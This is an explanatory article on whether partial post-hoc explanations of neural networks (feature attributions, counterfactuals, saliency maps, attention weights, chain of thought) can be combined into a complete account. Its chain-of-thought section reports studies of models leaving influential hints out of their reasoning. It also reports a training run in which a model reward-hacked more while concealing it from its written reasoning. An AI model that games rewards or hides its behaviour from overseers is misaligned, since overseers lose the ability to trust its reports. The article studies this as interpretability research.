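# Can partial post-hoc explanations of neural networks be combined into a complete account?

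## What makes an account of a neural network partial or complete?

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account produced after training, without changing the network's design. Some widely used types score how much each part of the input contributed to one output. Others give a small change to the input that would have flipped the decision, or display a language model's attention weights. All of them are partial because each answers one question about the model and leaves many others open. Whether they could be combined into a complete account of how the network works depends on what such an account must contain, and researchers have meant quite different things by "complete".

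### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a large calculation made up of small, similar steps. Its units, or neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

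Developers choose the number of layers, the fixed functions and the learning procedure, but training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that the image classifier ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters (weights and biases) and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to process a single picture.

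Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers start the residual stream, a running total at each token position that carries information from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the total in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from other token positions, in proportions (the attention weights) that each head computes for every input. A block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. A final matrix converts the stream into one score for every possible next token. Because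 each component adds its output to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write those scores as a sum of direct contributions, one per component. These contributions are not independent, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones have put into the stream.

### Why the file of weights is not an explanation

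In one sense, a network's weights and the code that runs them are a complete account of it. Gilpin and colleagues write that revealing all the operations and parameters always gives a "perfectly complete explanation" of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same point about single outputs. A trace of every step of the calculation from an input x to an output y is a formal proof that the network gives y for x. They call this trace the "straightforward explanation". A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), rates it highly for accuracy, precision and falsifiability. But the trace compresses nothing, and it does not explain the output in terms of the features or concepts that the network learned during training, which the paper describes as desirable.

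Those failings make the full trace useless to most people. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a trained network, but nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), ruled that handing over an algorithm does not give a person a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation of a credit decision. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal news report on the judgment, a detailed step-by-step description does not suffice either, so the full trace would also be excluded.

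People want a shorter account that is still true of the model, but one may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparably short way to value a position in Go, and any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to resemble Go, because much of what they have learned is particular facts that no general principle summarises, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. This is a serious worry for anyone seeking a short description of everything a network has learned. It is less of a worry for describing how the network uses what it has learned, just as the method for looking up a word can be described briefly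 even though the dictionary's contents can't. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks separate what they have learned from how they use it so neatly.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides some quantitative evidence of what is lost when an account is shortened. The researchers constructed mathematical proofs of how well each of 151 small transformers performs. Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. But proofs that used less knowledge of the model's mechanism also tended to be longer, so understanding the mechanism seems to make a short and true description possible. The models were tiny, and the link between knowledge of the mechanism and proof length is a correlation that the researchers call suggestive.

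A description can also be short because it is false or leaves out the wrong things. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes a 2013 experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness (telling nothing but the truth) and completeness (telling the whole truth) of explanations of a recommendation system. Completeness mattered for whether participants formed an accurate picture of the system. Gilpin and colleagues warn against relying on people's ratings alone, because people favour simple descriptions, and a developer who optimises for their approval may end up with explanations that persuade without informing.

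### Opacity depends on who is asking

Which omissions are harmless depends on who will use the description. Philosophers define opacity relative to a person too. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, called a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this definition to machine learning and explains what such elements are. An element might be a step in converting input to output, and it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final result. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, tie relevance to the person's goals. On this view, a network is opaque only to a particular person for a particular purpose, so a fact that removes the opacity for one person may not help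 another.

Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller can operate it by knowing what kind of data goes into the income, birth-date and address fields and which output to pass on. An engineer improving it needs to identify the variables between input and output, whether single parameters or higher-level representations, and know how to change them. An official examiner has to check that the system complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law. An applicant who was turned down wants to know why.

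A toy version of such a system shows how far apart the different explanations can be. Suppose the network has three inputs: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and years at the current address. It has two neurons between input and output. The debt neuron's activation is the amount by which debt exceeds half of income, and the residence neuron's is the number of years by which the applicant's stay falls short of three. Both are zero when there is no excess or shortfall. The output is then

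score = 10 − max(0, debt − ½ × income) − 2 × max(0, 3 − years)

and the bank lends if the score is zero or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 28 and moved in a year ago. Her debt neuron stands at 8 and her residence neuron at 2, so her score is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, and the bank refuses. A real credit network might have thousands of neurons, and none of them would come with a label.

### Local, global and holistic explanations

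A local explanation concerns one output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) describes a hypothetical journal that leaves its decisions to a machine. An editor tells an author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. "The bank would have lent to you if you had owed 26" is also a local post-hoc explanation. A global explanation, such as a plot of the average loan score against debt, describes a pattern across many inputs.

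Kästner and Crook call an explanation holistic if it captures the functional organisation of the whole trained model. They distinguish holistic explanations from global ones, and the loan network supports the distinction. The plot of average scores would cover every applicant and correctly show scores falling as debt rises. But it would blur the most important fact about the network, the threshold at half of income, because that threshold falls at a different level of debt for each income.

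All the loan explanations so far are output-based, meaning they draw only on the model's outputs and how those outputs change with the input. Explanations from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly, are also output-based, even though computing them requires access to the weights. So are a model's statements about itself. "Post-hoc" is a wider term, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also applies it to mechanistic interpretability, the research that takes a trained network apart, describes what the parts do, and tests the description by intervening on those parts.

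### Four meanings of "complete"

In work on feature attribution, the practice of giving each input feature a score for its contribution to one output, completeness is a rule of arithmetic. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its output for some baseline input. Integrated gradients, a method that Ferrando and colleagues describe, meets this rule by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Each feature's score is the distance that feature travels, multiplied by the average gradient along the way. For the refused applicant the result depends on the comparison:

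| Baseline applicant | Debt | Income | Residence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40, owes 10, 5 years at address | −8 | 0 | −4 | −12 |
| Earns 60, owes 10, 5 years at address | −5.1 | −2.9 | −4 | −12 |

Either baseline applicant would score 10, so the scores in each row correctly add up to the drop from 10 to −2. The upper row gives income a score of zero, although the network weighs every applicant's debt against income. "Sum property" is a better name for the rule than the usual terms, "completeness" and "efficiency", because a list of scores can satisfy it and still leave out most of what the network does.

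A functional account gives the model's output for every input in a stated range. Similarly, Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The scoring formula is a functional account of the loan network for all applicants. For applicants with at least three years at their address, a simpler rule predicts every decision: the network lends unless debt exceeds half of income by more than 10. The rule fails outside that range. For example, it predicts a loan for the refused applicant, whose debt exceeds half of her income by only 8. A functional account is therefore hard to judge unless its range is stated.

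Even a perfect account of a network's input-output behaviour leaves the inside of the network undetermined. We could replace the debt neuron with a "room" neuron whose activation is the amount by which half of income exceeds debt. Two more neurons would pass debt and income along unchanged, and the output would subtract debt − ½ × income + room where it used to subtract the debt neuron's activation. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the room neuron would be active when debt is below half of income, whereas the debt neuron was active when debt was above it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, in practice, models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and another through brittle shortcuts.

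A mechanistic account has to distinguish such networks. It describes the working parts, what each part does, and how they produce the output together, and researchers can test it by intervening on those parts. Holding the debt neuron at zero raises the applicant's score from −2 to 6. Holding the room neuron at zero in the rewired network leaves her score unchanged, because that neuron was already at zero for her. A mechanistic account can still be partial. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who find that a particular MLP retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may be correct but describe only one of several pathways that retrieve those facts. A complete mechanistic account would cover all of them. It would also provide a functional account for the same range of inputs, since the outputs could in principle be worked out from the mechanism, but a functional account does not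 provide the mechanism.

In the last and loosest meaning, which is probably the one most people use, an account is complete if it suffices for a given purpose. US lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The European court set a different standard in its case, which began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used, and the court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant could then learn that owing 26,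 or having lived two years at her address, would have been enough for approval. A US notice that only listed reasons would probably not meet this standard, and neither explanation would satisfy an examiner who suspects that length of residence is a proxy for national origin. In medicine, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that the ethical side of the black box problem can have solutions even where the technical side has none.

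Writers also use "complete" in ways that fall outside these four meanings. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a complete explanation as a union of explanations for every class the network could assign to an input. It deliberately aims to explain all the output probabilities rather than all the parameters. This is a reasonable goal, but such an explanation doesn't predict what the network will do on new inputs or describe its parts.

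### The question

Explanations of the same model are usually not combined. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) notes that explanation methods remain compartmentalised even when applied to the same network, and it proposes a maintained record that gathers the findings over the model's life. Such a record would hold an auditor's thousand attributions, a few hundred changes that flip a decision, and a global plot. The auditor would still have to work out what follows from these findings together that does not follow from any one of them. The answer may depend on whether the findings concern only outputs or also internal parts, and on whether the auditor only lists them, checks them against one another or uses them to design interventions. It will certainly depend on whether the auditor wants to predict the next decision or to know how the network reaches it. The question is therefore which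 partial explanations, combined in what way, could yield which kind of complete account.

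## What do explanations drawn from a model's outputs capture?

Most commonly used post-hoc explanations compare a model's output for one input with its outputs for other inputs. The methods differ in which other inputs they try and how they summarize the results, and these choices determine what an explanation can capture. The refused loan applicant, who earns 40, owes 28 and has lived at her address for a year, is a useful test case because we know the formula that produced her score of −2 and can check each explanation against it.

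### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the network around one input with a linear model. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it, the method perturbs the input and fits the simpler model to the results. The program makes many altered copies of the input x, runs the network f on each copy z, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. It then looks for the linear function g that minimises

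Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where w(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of g are the explanation, which the full method keeps short by also penalising g for using many features.

Both of the loan network's neurons are active for the applicant, so the score near her is exactly 4 − debt + ½ × income + 2 × years. With a narrow neighbourhood and no penalty, LIME finds those coefficients. A wider neighbourhood includes applicants who owe less than half of their income, whose debt doesn't affect the score. Suppose LIME uses five equally weighted copies of the applicant that differ only in debt, at 8, 18, 28, 38 and 48. The fitted coefficient for debt is then −0.74, but the real coefficient for someone who earns 40 is zero up to a debt of 20 and −1 above it.

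So LIME can show which features raise or lower the applicant's score, and roughly how steeply. It leaves out the bend at half of income, which is the most interesting thing about the network, and it doesn't show how much her features could change before the description stops holding.

A local sketch of this kind can still be enough to expose a bad model. LIME's developers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, showed this in 2016 with a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with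 LIME explanations, which marked the parts that led to each prediction. Only three still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients are rates of change, so they don't show how much of the applicant's result to attribute to her debt and how much to her income. Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, provide that division. SHAP is the widely used method that applies them to models.

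The features join one at a time, like players entering a game. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the method fills in the rest from other data. When feature j joins S, it contributes v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every order in which the features could join:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

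Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain j. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j.

Take a simpler bank that uses the score ½ × income − debt, and whose average customer earns 50 and owes 10. For the applicant, the four values of v are:

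| Features set to her values | Calculation | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ × 50 − 10 | 15 |
| Income | ½ × 40 − 10 | 10 |
| Debt | ½ × 50 − 28 | −3 |
| Income and debt | ½ × 40 − 28 | −8 |

If income joins first, it lowers the score from 15 to 10. If it joins second, it lowers the score from −3 to −8. Income contributes −5 and debt −18 in either order. These contributions are correct because she earns 10 less than average, at half a point per unit, and owes 18 more than average, at one point per unit. The order makes no difference because the model is additive, meaning that each feature adds a separate amount to the score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite proofs that SHAP recovers linear and additive models in general.

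The original loan network is not additive. SHAP can compare the refused applicant with someone who earns 60, owes 10 and has lived at the same address for five years. Raising that person's debt to 28 doesn't change the score, because 28 is still less than half of 60. Lowering the income to 40 doesn't change it either, but making both changes lowers it by eight points. SHAP splits this loss evenly, giving −4 to debt and −4 to income. It also gives −4 to residence. These SHAP values satisfy the sum property, and the even split is a reasonable way to divide the loss. But a reader couldn't tell from the three values that the changes in debt and income lowered the score only in combination.

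Someone also has to decide how to fill in the absent features, and Günther and colleagues describe two common choices. The interventional version draws the missing values from all customers. The observational version draws them only from customers who share the known values. Suppose a bank uses the score 20 − debt and ignores income, and that half of its customers earn 40 and owe 28 while the other half earn 60 and owe 8. For a customer who earns 40, the interventional version assigns −10 to debt and zero to income. The observational version assigns −5 to each, because knowing that a customer earns 40 is enough to infer that they owe 28.

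The interventional scores show what the model responds to, but to compute them SHAP has to run the model on customers who don't exist, such as one who earns 40 and owes 8. The observational scores show how much each fact would help an observer predict the output, so a feature that the model never uses can get a nonzero score. An examiner looking for discrimination could reach opposite conclusions about whether this bank uses income, depending on which scores the software computed.

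Sawant and Krejčí warn that LIME and SHAP can both give wrong explanations when features are correlated, as they are here. They also list as a limitation that equally accurate models of the same data may get very different feature rankings. Those differences are a fault only if the aim is to learn about the data. Two accurate models can rely on different features, and explanations of the models should then differ.

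Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of features to evaluate, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest scores are the gradients, ∂f/∂xⱼ for each feature j. For the refused applicant they are −1 for debt, ½ for income and 2 for years at the address, the same numbers that LIME gives in a narrow neighbourhood. For the person who earns 60, owes 10 and has lived at the same address for five years, all three gradients are zero, so no small change would affect the score. The zero gradient for debt does not show that the person's low debt had nothing to do with the approval.

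Integrated gradients deal with this problem by adding up gradients along a path. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the method by a formula that amounts to

score(j) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

where b is the baseline input and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The formula accounts for the scores of −5.1 for debt and −2.9 for income that the refused applicant received when the approved customer was the baseline. Debt rises by 18 along that path while income falls by 20, and the debt neuron stays at zero until debt overtakes half of income, five sevenths of the way along. Only the last two sevenths count, so debt gets −18 × 2/7 and income gets −20 × ½ × 2/7.

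SHAP gave −4 to each feature for the same pair of people. Neither result is wrong. The methods differ because SHAP changes the features one at a time, while integrated gradients changes them all together at a steady rate. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) set out to reduce this kind of disagreement between attribution methods in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*.

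The path crosses the threshold that the loan network depends on, but the integral gives only a total over the path, so the position of the threshold is lost. The baseline, which greatly affected the loan scores, is also hard to choose. Adebayo and colleagues describe it as an input that represents the absence of a feature, but it is often unclear what input would do that. If the baseline is a black picture, every black pixel gets a score of zero, because xⱼ − bⱼ is zero, even if the network recognises the object by a black patch.

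How faithful such scores are to the model's behaviour depends on which changes to the input are considered, and how large they are. Decker and colleagues measure infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, averaged over many perturbations. If the refused applicant pays off 2 of her debt, the gradients correctly predict that her score will rise by 2. If she pays off 18, they predict a rise of 18, but her score rises by only 8, for a squared error of 100.

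### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an input x that would have produced a different decision. This means finding the input x′ that minimises distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).

Which successful applicant is nearest to the refused one depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes in each feature, and count a year at an address the same as a thousand euros, the nearest one is identical except for one more year at her address. If we use straight-line distance instead, the nearest one owes about €27,600, earns about €40,200 and has lived at her address for about 1.8 years. This second answer is less helpful as advice. Measuring income and debt in euros rather than thousands would not change the first answer, but it would move the second to almost exactly one more year at her address, with hardly any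 change in debt or income. Even with a fixed distance measure, there may be ties, and Günther and colleagues note that counterfactual explanations, unlike gradients and SHAP scores, are not always unique.

A counterfactual identifies a change that is sufficient to flip the decision, but not which features lowered the score most. The applicant's debt took eight points off her score and her short residence took off four, yet the first counterfactual mentions only residence, because an extra year of it adds two points. An attribution that ranked debt first would be consistent with this counterfactual. A single counterfactual also reveals little about other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how simple a model is, counterfactuals and several other local explanations can be uninformative about it.

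### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Nobody has a formula for a real image classifier to check the explanations against. Researchers usually display its feature attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that it is a poor way to judge a map to ask whether it looks convincing, for example because it highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about a classifier, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar.

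"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputes the saliency map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels. The network can reach more than 95% accuracy on its training images only by memorising them, and it can do no better than guess on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot be explaining how the images relate to those labels.

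Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU as it works backwards through the network, which produces sharp, attractive maps, but these barely changed even when the researchers had randomised every layer. Combining guided backpropagation with GradCAM failed in the same way.

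With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it became scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the input image remains visible in the result.

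Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may well look alike. They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from the picture's most obvious content. In one, a network had to identify a shape added next to a digit. In another, each image paired an object such as an espresso with a distractor such as a baboon, and only the object determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. It highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for untrained ones.

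This criticism refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The method still failed on ordinary photographs, where a developer could not use its maps to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they argue more broadly that passing the test means little, since both methods can pass it when the task is suitable.

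Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. Decker and colleagues list randomisation checks among the standard measures of attribution quality, alongside faithfulness and robustness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to a new image classifier called HiT and finds that the maps change greatly when the weights do. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that inference, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

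### A model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The model generates this text token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the chain of thought is also an output. It reads like an account of how the model reached the answer and, unlike a list of scores, can mention anything. Researchers still have to test whether it mentions what influenced the answer.

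Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. A few switches probably had other causes, since any change to a prompt can change a close decision, and in those cases the reasoning could not be expected to mention the hint.

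In 10,276 cases where a hint influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, as judged by another language model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It varied about as much with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%.

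Acknowledgement is hard to measure reliably. For the professor hint, the judge found it in 53.9% of cases, while a second procedure that began with a keyword search found it in 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented the professor's opinion as irrelevant. The wording of hints probably also affects the rate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, compared with 39% in an earlier study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints are part of the reason.

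By keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern. Of its 10,506 cases, 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the answer, and 11.8% in neither. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

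Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

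Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. But in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

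LIME and SHAP have weaknesses too, but a fixed procedure computes their scores from the model's outputs. A model's written reasoning, by contrast, is learned, and the model can learn to leave things out. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that this reasoning may remain highly informative for monitoring even when it doesn't match the internal computation. That seems right when a model writes, for example, that it is about to exploit the grading system, which gives an overseer good reason to investigate. If the reasoning mentions no such problem, that is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially after training that penalised such admissions.

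## What do attention weights show about how a transformer reaches its output?

LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from outside the network, whereas a transformer computes attention weights itself and uses them to produce its output. Software can display these weights as a map of which words each head attended to. Because the map accurately records one step in the calculation, many researchers have read it as an explanation of the model's output. Whether that reading is justified depends on what else goes into a head's output.

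### What an attention head computes

A head takes the residual-stream vector at each token position and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of each token it can attend to, and adds up the products to get a score. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key, the whole calculation is

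A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = A × V × W

The softmax function turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The output matrix W converts the weighted sum of value vectors into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. According to Sawant and Krejčí, queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information moves.

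As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out, the output for token i is then a plain sum over the tokens j that it attends to:

output(i) = Σ α(i, j) × f(j)

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight and f(j) is token j's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their vectors f have lengths 0.1 and 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, but a map of the weights would make the first look more important.

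So the weights don't show what information the head moved, why it attended where it did, what the MLP layers then did with that information, or whether any of it affected the output.

### The dispute of 2019

Attention predates the transformer, and the debate over whether it explains a model's predictions began with simpler networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied networks that read a text in both directions, produce one vector per word, and predict from a weighted average of those vectors, computed by a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, highly weighted words should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

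Neither expectation held up well. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged about 0.44 on film reviews, but only 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes when the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the figures rose to about 0.67 and 0.77. This is probably because the vector at each word in the original networks already contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. The same is true of every transformer layer after the first.

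They then kept the rest of each network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the network had put a high weight on "waste" and given the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. A search found weights that emphasised different words, including "was", and still produced 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. Across the classification datasets, the search looked for the most different weights that would change the output by no more than 0.01. The weights it found were often almost as different from the originals as the measure allows. In one exception, changing the weights did change a network's predictions for patients it had classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their notes determined the classification.

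Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence from correlations convincing, but not the evidence from replaced weights, because Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text separately without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight barely reduced accuracy. On one of them, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. A network that doesn't need its attention weights can be expected to give the same output when they are changed.

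A fairer test was to train whole new networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the new attention patterns could not differ as much from the original's as Jain and Wallace's had. On film reviews, for example, a new network had clearly different attention, but its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average.

They next gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that looks at words one at a time, as a fixed guide to how much each word should count:

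| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights guided another classifier better than the alternative did on three of the four datasets, and equally well on the fourth. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but the result shows which words are useful for the task, and weights that guide one classifier well don't necessarily describe how another reached its answer.

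Much of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the output, and held that if several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. An alternative set of weights doesn't make a plausible explanation worthless, but they accepted that if a model can make the same prediction with very different attention weights, we can't tell from the weights alone how its inputs lead to its outputs.

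### Different weights can give the same output

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides argued mainly from experiments. Within months of that debate, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text is long enough compared with the dimension of a head's value vectors, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output.

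An attention head can produce the same output from very different weights. Suppose a head has one-dimensional values, and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although the middle token gets the least weight in the first set and most of the weight in the second. In general, with n tokens and values of dimension d, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, while keeping them positive and summing to 1. The heads of BERT, a widely studied language model, have 64-dimensional values, so their weights can be changed in this way for any text of more than 65 tokens.

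Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are hard to interpret as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version whose weights are never negative and still add up to 1.

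The proof lets the weights vary freely, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises this objection and finds that, under this restriction, whether the output uniquely determines the weights depends heavily on the dimension of the keys. Some of Brunner's alternatives are therefore weights that the head could never produce. The recorded weights are still the ones the transformer computed for each input, but the proof rules out assuming that every feature of them affected the output.

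### Value vectors and attention sinks

Kobayashi and colleagues suggested measuring the length of the weighted vector α × f instead of the weight α alone, and applied both measures to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give very high weights to the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages and carries no content. By the new measure, this token contributes little, because heads that attend to it strongly tend to give it a short vector f (the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that was almost invisible in the weights.

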